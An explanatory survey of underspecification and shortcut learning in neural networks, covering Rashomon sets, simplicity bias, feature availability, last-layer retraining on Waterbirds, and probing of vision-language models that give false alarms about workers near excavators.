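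Networks with a single layer never learned nesting, whatever the seed, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and other settings. The seed can also affect which rule a network learns for forming English questions. To turn "the cat that can swim will sleep" into a question, a speaker moves "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, and not "can", which comes first. Some training data leave open whether the rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary or the first one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that, on one mixture of such data, most six-layer networks applied the correct rule every time, while some with other seeds never did.

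### Rashomon sets

Statisticians study a closely related problem under the name of the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a family of models F and a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

{f in F : R(f) ≤ R(f_best) + ε},

where R is the error on the available data and f_best is the model with the lowest error. Predictive multiplicity means that members of this set give conflicting predictions for the same individual. Two yes/no models that are each 90% accurate can disagree about as many as 20% of people, if they never make the same mistake.

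Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that this conflict concerns familiar kinds of case, whereas work on underspecification looks mainly at unfamiliar ones. The conflict matters most when a prediction affects somebody's life. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines it in predictions of whether offenders will reoffend. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that measuring the conflict would help providers of high-risk systems meet a duty under the EU's AI law to report how well a system performs for specific individuals.

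Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose making the models agree by correcting labels that no good model can predict, repairing local biases with extra labelled data, and adjusting pairs of models where they conflict. This may well make decisions about familiar cases less arbitrary, but it helps less with a molecular smiley, because there is no labelled data to show which model is biased. D'Amour and colleagues also warn that averaging the members of F* can work less well than carefully choosing one, because some of them may generalise badly.

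### Looking for rival concepts on purpose

Changing the seed is a weak way to find the other members of F*. If the learner has a strong bias towards one feature, every run may use that feature, and their agreement will hide the fact that another rule fits just as well. Teney and colleagues therefore trained several models together and penalised them for being alike. For each model they calculated the input gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For two models f₁ and f₂, the penalty on an input x was

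cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. The models then respond to different changes in the input.

With this penalty alone, the models tended to differ in useless ways, each relying on a few isolated pixels. A second penalty discouraged sensitivity to changes that would not occur in realistic images. Teney and colleagues tried the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a vehicle and a piece of clothing. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. Ordinary training produced a model that used only the handwritten digit. It scored almost 100% when the digit determined the correct answer and about 50%, no better than guessing, when one of the other pictures did. Teney and colleagues then trained eight models with both penalties, and refined and combined them to get good classifiers for all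 four pictures. These classifiers averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for models trained directly on the four test tasks.

Those results use the best model for each test, which requires already knowing which picture matters. The same problem arose with microscope slides of possible tumours. On slides from unfamiliar hospitals, the method raised the best accuracy from 68.4% to 82.5%, but the model that did best on one group of hospitals was typically not the best on another. Choosing among the models therefore took information from outside the training data, though fewer than 1,000 labelled slides from the new hospitals were enough to rank them almost perfectly.

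### Which example to label next

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses disagreement between classifiers to decide which pictures a person should label. Suppose every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. The method trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, each of which must classify the labelled pictures correctly. On unlabelled pictures from the place where people will use the system, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer is little help in predicting the other's. Rewarding opposite answers would not work, because a head that reversed every answer of the other would still be using the same feature. Ideally, one head classifies by animal and the other by background. A person then labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert,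 and keeps the head that gets them right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of land birds and water birds, using training data in which each kind of bird appeared only against its usual background. They measured each model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Two ordinary networks combined scored 34.8%, while the new method scored 82.4% after receiving 16 labels. In a simpler task that paired digits with vehicles, one label was enough to find the right head. On a set of celebrity photographs, however, the method reached 55%, while a rival method reached 81% when tuned with labels for the groups at risk.

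The choice of label matters in the smile example too. All four short rules exclude a speck of dust, so labelling dust "no" removes none of them. Labelling the molecular smiley "no" removes one rule. Labelling the large painted smile "no" removes two, and the two that remain agree about everything that exists. That one label is enough if the learner considers only these four rules.

Disagreement between candidate models can flag a case only if the case is in the unlabelled collection and at least one model classifies it differently. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) notes that this method cannot detect errors shared by every model. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found a similar problem when language models wrote programs from incomplete instructions. For between 50% and 73% of the incomplete tasks in a collection of short programming tasks,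 depending on the setting, ten programs from the same model all behaved alike. Their agreement gave no sign that the instructions allowed another reading.

### Large pretrained models

Developers pretrain most current language models on a vast amount of text, then fine-tune them by training them more briefly for particular tasks. Either stage can leave open which concept the model learns. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The 100 resulting models had similar test scores but differed in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and American employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

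Repeating pretraining is expensive, so van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released a set of language models for studying how results vary between runs. The set has ten runs, with different random seeds, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that such models give to the next word. The larger models diverged early in training and then slowly became more alike, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions remained least consistent for rare words and for words such as nouns and verbs. Greater size may therefore reduce the influence of the seed, but least where the training data are sparse.

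Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, investigated where such differences come from. They pretrained 278 small networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned the networks to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside. The pretraining errors were all within 5% of one another, and the typical network correctly solved 89% of new problems of the same kind. On problems that mixed cities from the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

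The cause was largely the representation, r(x) in the earlier formula. Yang and Park trained two poor networks to imitate the internal activity of one of the best, and their accuracy on mixed problems rose to about 28%. When the two were instead trained to imitate its outputs on the pretraining text, their accuracy stayed at about 7%. Networks that give much the same answers can therefore differ internally in ways that affect which rule later training produces. Yang and Park saw a similar improvement in language models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, on questions that required combining two facts.

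Many abilities vary much less. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared language models trained with three seeds on a wide range of grammatical distinctions. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and larger gaps tended to occur on distinctions the models had learned poorly.

Outsiders can seldom repeat such comparisons on the largest models because developers rarely release several versions trained with different seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges this difficulty. Yang and Park leave open whether models pretrained at that scale still differ so much from seed to seed.

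## When several features fit the labels, which one does a network use?

Random seeds explain some of the differences between runs, but networks are more likely to use some features than others. Networks trained in the ordinary way on Teney and colleagues' collages used the handwritten digit, although the other three pictures in each collage fitted the labels just as well.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. *Shortcuts*, a plainer account by the same researchers in The Gradient, argues that shortcut learning underlies many failures that look unrelated, including face recognition that makes more errors on minority groups and hiring software biased towards men.

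This definition identifies a shortcut by its later failure, so it cannot be used to predict which feature a network will use. A more formal definition does not help much. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) prove in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that every classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut feature. But their proof takes the classifier's own answers as the feature, so the theorem adds little to the fact that the classifier makes mistakes. Explaining which feature a network uses requires identifying what leads it to rely on one feature rather than another during training.

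### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 pictures, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They first tested which features they could read from untrained versions of two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. To do this, they trained probes, which are small classifiers, on each network's internal activity. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

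They then trained the networks on pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When the features were colour and shape, the trained networks represented colour much more clearly. When they were shape and texture, the networks represented shape more clearly. The untrained networks had shown the same order. In some layers of AlexNet, training even made the less clearly represented feature harder to decode than before training, although it predicted every label.

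Probes show what a network represents, but some of that may have no effect on its answers, so a second experiment examined the answers. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The first half carried an easy feature, which a single layer of a network can extract. The second half carried a difficult feature, which depended on how the digits combined, so no single digit gave any information about it. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy feature did, from 50% to 100%. They measured how much a network relied on each feature by testing the network on inputs where the other feature no longer predicted the label.

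When the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the difficult feature, which was right 90% of the time. They clearly did not just use the more accurate feature. The exact crossover point is uncertain because there were only 256 training examples and five runs for each setting.

Researchers call this simplicity bias, meaning that training tends to produce networks that compute simple functions. It is probably also why networks learn to add instead of memorising 992 sums, so it is not a defect in itself. Goodman's grue puzzle left open which language to measure simplicity in. For a neural network, the answer seems to depend partly on which features can already be read from the network before training.

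Hermann and Lampinen also found that separately trained networks represented pictures more similarly when they had learned to classify by an easier feature. On a scale where 1 means that two networks have the same pattern of similarities between pictures, pairs trained to classify by shape scored 0.62 and pairs trained to classify by texture scored 0.41.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how often it agrees with the label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data from a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. For a label y of +1 or −1,

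z_s = yμ_s + noise and z_c = yμ_c + noise.

Each feature predicts the label by its sign, and a larger μ makes the sign right more often. The two noise terms have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The network never receives these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut feature cause larger changes in the input without making it any better at predicting the label. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by passing a feature through several layers of a random network, which buries it deeper in the input.

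Some reliance on the shortcut feature is reasonable here, because it does carry information about the label. The researchers therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier. They gave both of them 900 inputs that covered all combinations of the two features evenly, including combinations that seldom occur in training, such as a strongly positive shortcut with a strongly negative core. With answers ŷ of +1 or −1, the measure is

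reliance = |average of ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ × sign(z_c)|.

A classifier's reliance is +1 if it uses only the shortcut feature and −1 if it uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the best classifier's reliance.

### A worked case

In one of their settings the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut feature 0.85, and the shortcut is amplified 64 times as much. These predictivities require μ_c = 1.28 and μ_s = 1.04. Because the noise terms are correlated, the best weight for each feature is proportional to its own μ minus 0.6 times the other's. That gives 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27 for the shortcut and 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 = 0.66 for the core. The best classifier answers +1 when

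0.27z_s + 0.66z_c > 0.

The amplification does not affect this rule, since a classifier can cancel it by dividing by 64. The table compares the rule with three others. Its last column gives each rule's accuracy after a distribution shift that makes the shortcut feature random.

| Rule | Reliance | Accuracy on held-out data | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | −0.67 | 90.7% | 88.3% |
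| Core feature only | −1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Equal reliance on both | 0 | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| Shortcut feature only | +1 | 85.0% | 50.0% |

A network that relied equally on both features would have a shortcut bias of 0 − (−0.67) = 0.67. Given an input with z_s = 1 and z_c = −1, it would output +1, while the best classifier would output −1. Yet it would score only 0.7 percentage points below the best classifier on held-out data, a gap that could easily go undetected with 1,000 test examples. It would also score the same as a classifier that used only the core feature, although their scores differ by 11 points after the shift.

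Hermann and colleagues found that networks trained at these settings had a shortcut bias, which grew with the number of layers. Nonlinearity also increased the bias. Linear networks, which only add up weighted inputs however many layers they have, were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias. The most common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero.

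The same thing happened with pictures. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features and trained an image network, ResNet-18, to predict the label. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. A large circle is no simpler than a small one, so availability covers more than simplicity. This may be one reason networks often classify objects by their backgrounds, which usually fill most of the picture.

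### Why the more available feature wins

The theoretical explanation uses an approximation for very wide networks, in which training works much like a weighted vote. Each labelled example influences the answer for a new input according to how similar the two are. This similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on the network's design. It breaks down into basic patterns called eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue, and training fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first. The remaining error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue and t the training time. If a shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times the core feature's, then by the time training has halved the error in the core pattern, it has cut the error in the shortcut pattern to about a thousandth of its starting value.

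Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to calculate how sensitive a trained two-layer network is to a small change in each feature's amplification. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, which is always the more amplified one when the features are equally predictive. In the worked case, the product is about 66 (64 × 1.04) for the shortcut and 1.28 for the other feature, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut. The same would be true at any amplification ratio above about 1.24. The calculation assumes very little noise and simplifies the kernel, and it predicts the direction of the bias but not its size in a trained network.

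Linear networks can still learn shortcuts for a different reason. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, considered data that fall into clusters, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut feature. They showed that larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so a linear network learns to use them sooner. Large clusters also keep more influence after training. If the cluster averages are at right angles to one another, the weight that a linear network gives to a cluster is

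πm / (V + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its average from zero, and V is the average spread within clusters. Take one cluster with 90% of the examples and another with 10%, both with m = 1. If the clusters have no spread, both weights are 1. If V = 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the large cluster has about five times as much influence.

This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, because the two results measure different things. Lim and colleagues' weights minimise the squared error on the training data, so a linear network that uses them relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the data justify. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that amount. A designer who wants a network to ignore the shortcut has to address both the justified reliance and any excess.

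A third account, by Li, Gai and Zhang, treats training as a game between the examples. Each example pushes the network towards using either the core feature or the shortcut feature, and its payoff is the amount by which its own error falls. An example does better when the others push the same way. Suppose that the network has already learned some of the shortcut, and that one choice of values in their model gives these payoffs:

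| | Others push towards the core feature | Others push towards the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Example pushes towards the core feature | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Example pushes towards the shortcut | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The examples would all gain most if every one of them pushed towards the core feature. But when the others are evenly split, an example gains 0.3 on average by pushing towards the core feature and 0.45 by pushing towards the shortcut, so the examples drift towards the shortcut. Pushing towards the core feature brings the larger gain only once more than 57% of examples do it. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that under their assumptions, training on all the examples at once ends with every example pushing towards the shortcut.

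Training in small random batches has the opposite effect in their model, because each example then interacts only with others in its batch. With one example per batch, nothing opposes that example's push, so the value is 1.2 for the core push and 0.6 for the shortcut push.

The evidence for this account is fairly weak. The account assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features. In a test on coloured digits, where colour agreed with the label 90% of the time, training on all the examples at once gave 97.10% accuracy and training in batches of 128 gave 98.06%. The test pictures had the same link between colour and label as the training pictures, so these figures hardly measure reliance on colour. Small batches also do not always prevent shortcut learning, since Hermann and colleagues trained their biased networks in batches of 64.

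### Which camera took the picture

Unlike the shortcuts in these experiments, which people can easily see, those studied by Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) in *Invisible Shortcuts* are traces that people normally cannot see, left in the pixels by the camera or by later processing. In a very large collection of captioned web pictures, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. ImageNet's categories also differ slightly in how their JPEG files were compressed. The association between category and compression is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.067 in a larger version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to such traces, though their training also differed in minor ways.

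A controlled experiment gives better evidence of the cause. The researchers assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet category and recompressed the training pictures, varying the share that received their category's setting. As that share rose, the trained networks relied more on compression. They became less accurate on the original test pictures and more accurate on test pictures compressed like the training set. They also became better at detecting how pictures had been resized and which make of camera took them, although the experiment had not linked either to the categories.

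Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures that differed in how strongly camera settings were associated with the subject. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily misled by camera differences. It is hard to say how much this matters for ordinary networks, because natural associations are much weaker than the strongest artificial ones.

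### What shifts the choice

The most direct remedy is to make the shortcut feature less predictive, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in a small share of training episodes. This requires knowing what the shortcut is. Another remedy is to make the shortcut less available. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds photographed against land or water, keeping the birds' predictivity at 0.99. The networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, or when the background was partly covered, had no colour or had added noise. These changes also worked on a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the pretraining itself reduced reliance on the background.

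Augmentation, which alters training pictures at random while keeping their labels, can weaken a shortcut without anyone having to label the shortcut. Stojnić and colleagues added blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey to a standard training procedure, which greatly reduced sensitivity to both processing and camera traces. Accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted pictures, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renderings, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Fewer camera traces may not fully explain these gains, because blurring and removing colour also make texture and colour less available.

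They also modified networks after training by adding one layer, which they trained so that a second classifier could no longer read the compression settings from the layer's output. This reduced sensitivity to other traces as well and often improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, but it sometimes lowered accuracy for networks that were not very sensitive to begin with. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing one shortcut could strengthen others, so the benefit may depend on how closely the shortcuts are related.

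Language is another source of information about what a category means. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested two ways of using a pretrained language model. Their explicit method trains the image network to represent two pictures as similar when the language model represents descriptions of their categories as similar. Their implicit method passes the image network's output through a fixed part of the language model before classification. One task was to distinguish men from women after training mostly on blonde women and non-blond men. Another was to distinguish land birds from water birds after training on birds in their usual settings. The table gives accuracy on the pictures where the shortcut, hair colour or setting, led to the wrong answer.

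| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Explicit method | Implicit method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without blonde hair | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Blonde men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Land birds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Water birds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Both methods helped, but the networks still misclassified about four in five water birds on land, whereas guessing would have misclassified half. They were still classifying most of these birds by the background. The figures for the implicit method are hard to interpret because Gowda and colleagues trained it with a different optimisation algorithm and a much lower learning rate than the explicit one. On an ordinary test of small pictures, the implicit method reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 93.4%.

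### Predicting the choice before training

If designers can name the candidate features, they can often predict which one a network will favour. Probing the untrained network correctly predicted the order of preference among colour, shape and texture, and it takes very little computation. Simple statistics of the data can also help. In the coloured digits, colour accounted for 25% of the variation between pictures and the digit's class for 17%, and the network learned colour first.

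How strongly a network will rely on the favoured feature is harder to predict, because it depends on the network's depth, the type of unit, data augmentation and earlier training. When features are closely matched, the network's choice between them may be due to chance, as it was for many of the small networks that learned to classify strings of brackets.

With real photographs, the main difficulty is knowing which features to compare. Lim and colleagues proposed measuring a feature's availability by how well a set of labels lines up with the leading eigenfunctions of a network's kernel. For the bird pictures and a collection of celebrity portraits, availability was higher for the shortcut labels than for the correct ones. But they had found those shortcut labels by examining a trained network's answers, so the measure confirmed a choice they already knew about. They also report that it can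 miss one shortcut when a stronger one dominates the data. A designer who compared shape, texture and background would not have thought to include JPEG compression, and could have discovered its influence only by testing the trained network on recompressed pictures.

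## Can a model register the intended distinction and still classify by another?

Testing a network on recompressed pictures can show that it classifies by JPEG compression, but not whether it also registers what the pictures show. A network that classifies by a shortcut feature may never have extracted the core feature, or it may have extracted it and given it too little weight. If we write the network as f(x) = g(r(x)), the first fault is in the representation r and the second is in the decision rule g. Both can produce the same wrong answers, so telling them apart requires changing the input in a well-chosen way or examining the network's internal activity.

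### Birds on the wrong background

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The task is to decide whether the bird is a land bird or a water bird. Since the background is also either land or water, the pictures fall into four groups. The two groups in which bird and background match contain 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures. The other 240 pictures show water birds on land or land birds on water. A network that used only the background would classify about 95% of the training pictures correctly but get every picture in the two mismatched groups wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

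In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
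|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any mismatched pictures was less accurate than guessing on its worst group. On grey backgrounds, without further training, it was almost as accurate as the network trained on balanced pictures. Removing the background makes the task a little easier for any network, but the balanced network gained only about three points, while this one gained nearly 56. It could tell the two kinds of bird apart, but it still classified most pictures in its worst group by the background.

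Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks simply prefer backgrounds by reversing the task, so that the background determined the label and the bird was the shortcut feature. A network trained only on pictures where the two matched scored 36.1% on its worst group, and 92.7% when the bird was removed. In both tasks, the network had learned both features, but the shortcut feature interfered with classification.

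The network's score for a Waterbirds picture is roughly the sum of its score for the bird alone and its score for the background alone. Suppose that positive scores mean "water bird", and that a particular duck contributes +2 and a forest contributes −3. The duck in the forest scores −1, so the network classifies it as a land bird. The duck still contributes +2 against a grey background, but the background contributes about 0, so the network classifies the duck correctly.

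### Retraining the last layer

If the core feature is present but outweighed, changing the weights should be enough to correct the classification. Kirichenko and colleagues took networks trained in the ordinary way and replaced the last layer, keeping the earlier layers fixed. They trained the new layer on a small held-out set in which all the groups were equally common. In the duck example, a new layer that cut the background's contribution to a fifth of its original size would give a score of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the image would be classified correctly.

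They tried this on Waterbirds, on celebrity portraits, and on two collections of text. For the portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut feature was gender. In one text collection, the task was to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and the shortcut was words such as "never". In the other, the task was to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut was mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

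| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Contradiction | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, this recovered all the accuracy lost to the shortcut, measured against the 91.9% achieved by the network trained on balanced pictures. The gains on text were smaller. Average accuracy fell in every task because the averages weight the groups in the same proportions as the training data, and a shortcut feature improves accuracy on data with those proportions.

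This is a very direct test of the smiling-face argument. The old and new classifiers share the same r and differ only in g, so they have the same internal ability to discriminate between pictures. Yet the new one largely classifies by the bird, while the old one is often misled by the background. The balanced pictures supplied the information that people wanted the bird rather than the background, and someone had to know that the background was the shortcut feature in order to assemble them. Qiu and colleagues later removed the need for a balanced set by giving extra weight to withheld training examples on which the network has a large error. That presumably requires the training data to contain some exceptions to the shortcut.

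Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that group DRO mainly improved a network's last layer, g, although researchers had often assumed that a network robust to shortcuts must have a better representation, r. Group DRO is a training method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After the researchers retrained the last layer of both networks, the group DRO network scored 90.0% and the ordinary one 91.1%, which indicates that the ordinary network's representation was just as good. They found much the same on their other datasets.

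### When the core feature is partly missing

Waterbirds is a favorable test for this method because the networks had already learned a lot about birds before training on it. Izmailov and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds pictures and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. Networks that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds. The experiment therefore shows that a network can keep a core feature while classifying by a different one, but it does little to show that training on data with shortcuts creates the core feature.

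Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, which determined the label. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks used only that digit and scored 0% on test pictures where the two halves disagreed. Yet when the bottom half was a 7 or a 9, a new last layer could distinguish the two with 99% accuracy.

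The 99% should be compared with a control, because a network that has learned about any digits may leave 7s and 9s readable by accident. A network trained on the top halves alone gave 92%, so most of the 99% did not depend on learning the bottom half. With coats and dresses, or cars and trucks, the network trained on whole pictures did no better than this control. When the top digit disagreed with the label in as few as 1% of the training pictures, the networks beat the control on all three tasks.

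*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) reports a partial loss that is easier to explain. Each training picture combined a digit with a photograph of a car, a truck, a cat or a dog, and the photograph determined the label. The digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and the other digit only with trucks and dogs. A network could therefore get every label right by telling vehicles from animals and reading the digit, without telling a car from a truck.

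The trained network did almost exactly that. On test pictures that combined digits and photographs freely, it was right 49% of the time, roughly the half in which the digit agreed with the photograph. It labelled 99% of dogs shown with a 1 as cats. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy to 68%, about halfway to the 88% reached by a network trained on the photographs alone. The distinction between vehicles and animals, which the training labels required, remained almost intact at 97%.

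Here the fault is partly in r, so adjusting g cannot fully correct it. Du suggests that information about the finer distinction disappears in the middle layers, but notes that such extreme arrangements may be rare outside artificial data. This loss of information is consistent with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training can make an unused feature harder to read.

Noise in the core feature matters too. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network that learns from a core feature and a shortcut feature. Let c be the amount of noise in the relation between the core feature and the label, and s the amount in the relation between the shortcut feature and the label. Training error is lowest when the network gives the core feature a share of the weight equal to

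s² / (c² + s²).

If c = 1 and s = 2, the share is 0.8. Ye and colleagues prove that in this case, if the model was first trained for long enough, retraining its last layer brings the error to at most 1.25 times the lowest possible. If c = 2 and s = 1, the share is 0.2. The new last layer must then amplify a faint core feature, which also amplifies the useless shortcut.

In experiments on joined pictures where the core feature was the noisier one, the network was a worse starting point for retraining after ordinary training than before it. Waterbirds is easy by this measure because the bird always determines the label and the background disagrees with the label 5% of the time. In many practical tasks, such as diagnosis from X-rays with unreliable labels, the core feature may well be the noisier one.

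### A worker and an excavator

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. A vision encoder turns the picture into a representation, which a language model uses to write the answer. Such a model has many more opportunities than a bird classifier to register something and leave it out of its answer.

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, studied false alarms about construction workers being hit by excavators. A model that wrongly reports a danger may have failed to see the worker or the excavator, or failed to register the distance between them. It may also have registered all of this and still answered from a learned association between workers, excavators and danger. To separate these explanations, Zhou made 355 pairs of scenes, each from a real site photograph. Zhou removed all the workers from the photograph, then pasted the same worker close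 to the excavator in one version and well away from it in the other, at about the same level on the ground. In the question to the model, Zhou defined the hazard by the excavator's operating zone and asked for one word, HAZARD or SAFE.

Two models of similar size were tested: Qwen2.5-VL-7B called 74% of the safe scenes hazardous, and InternVL3.5-8B called all of them hazardous. Qwen classified both scenes correctly in only 47 of the 355 pairs.

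Zhou then trained probes to tell near scenes from far ones using the models' internal activity, and tested each probe only on held-out pairs. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen near scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen far one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes reached 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, while the models' own answer scores reached only 0.68 and 0.63.

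To describe what went wrong, Zhou split the answer score into parts. The score S is the logarithm of the odds of HAZARD over SAFE, so the model answers HAZARD when S is above zero. For a scene with a worker,

S = b + Δn + noise,

where n is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if the worker is far. The offset b is the average score of a far scene, and Δ is the average increase from moving the worker close. For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was 1.03. Moving the worker changed the score in the right direction, but a typical far scene was already above zero.

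Scenes with no worker helped identify where the offset came from. The table gives rounded average scores and the share of scenes for which the model wrote HAZARD.

| Scene | Qwen: score | Qwen: HAZARD | InternVL: score | InternVL: HAZARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker removed | −0.8 | 11% | 4.8 | 100% |
| Worker far away | 0.7 | 76% | 8.0 | 100% |
| Worker near | 1.3 | 85% | 9.1 | 100% |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as then moving that worker into danger. The ratio for InternVL was 3.2. Qwen's concept was closer to "a worker and an excavator are both present" than to "the worker is within reach of the excavator". InternVL's was broader, since an excavator and a question about danger were enough for it to apply.

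But the offset cannot be the whole explanation. Subtracting b from every score would leave the scores in the same order, so the AUROCs would remain 0.68 and 0.63. The scores also vary a great deal between scenes for reasons unrelated to the worker's position, and no threshold could remove that variation.

Zhou partly corrected Qwen's answers by altering its internal activity to lower the hazard score only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. Qwen then cleared 58% of the far scenes while still catching 78% of the near ones. Raising the threshold until Qwen caught the same share of near scenes would have cleared only 36% of the far ones. Applying the same alteration to every scene did little better than moving the threshold. None of the alterations Zhou tried changed any of InternVL's answers, because its offset was too large.

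The near/far probe's success on the edited scenes did not carry over to ordinary photographs. On 140 unedited photographs, half of which people had marked as showing a worker within an excavator's reach, Qwen caught 93% of the violations but cleared only 11% of the safe scenes. The probe scored 0.52 on these photographs, hardly better than guessing. The probe had learned to detect the position of a single pasted worker, which is not quite the distinction that site inspectors care about. The study is strong evidence that the models register a relevant difference in the edited scenes and underuse it, but it does not establish whether they register the right difference in ordinary photographs.

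### How much of the failure is perceptual

Even in the edited scenes, some of Qwen's 263 false alarms began with perceptual errors. In 22 cases the model failed to register the worker or the machine, and in another 47 it misread the distance. In 154 cases (59%), the probes read everything correctly but the answer was still wrong. The remaining 40 fell into a residual category.

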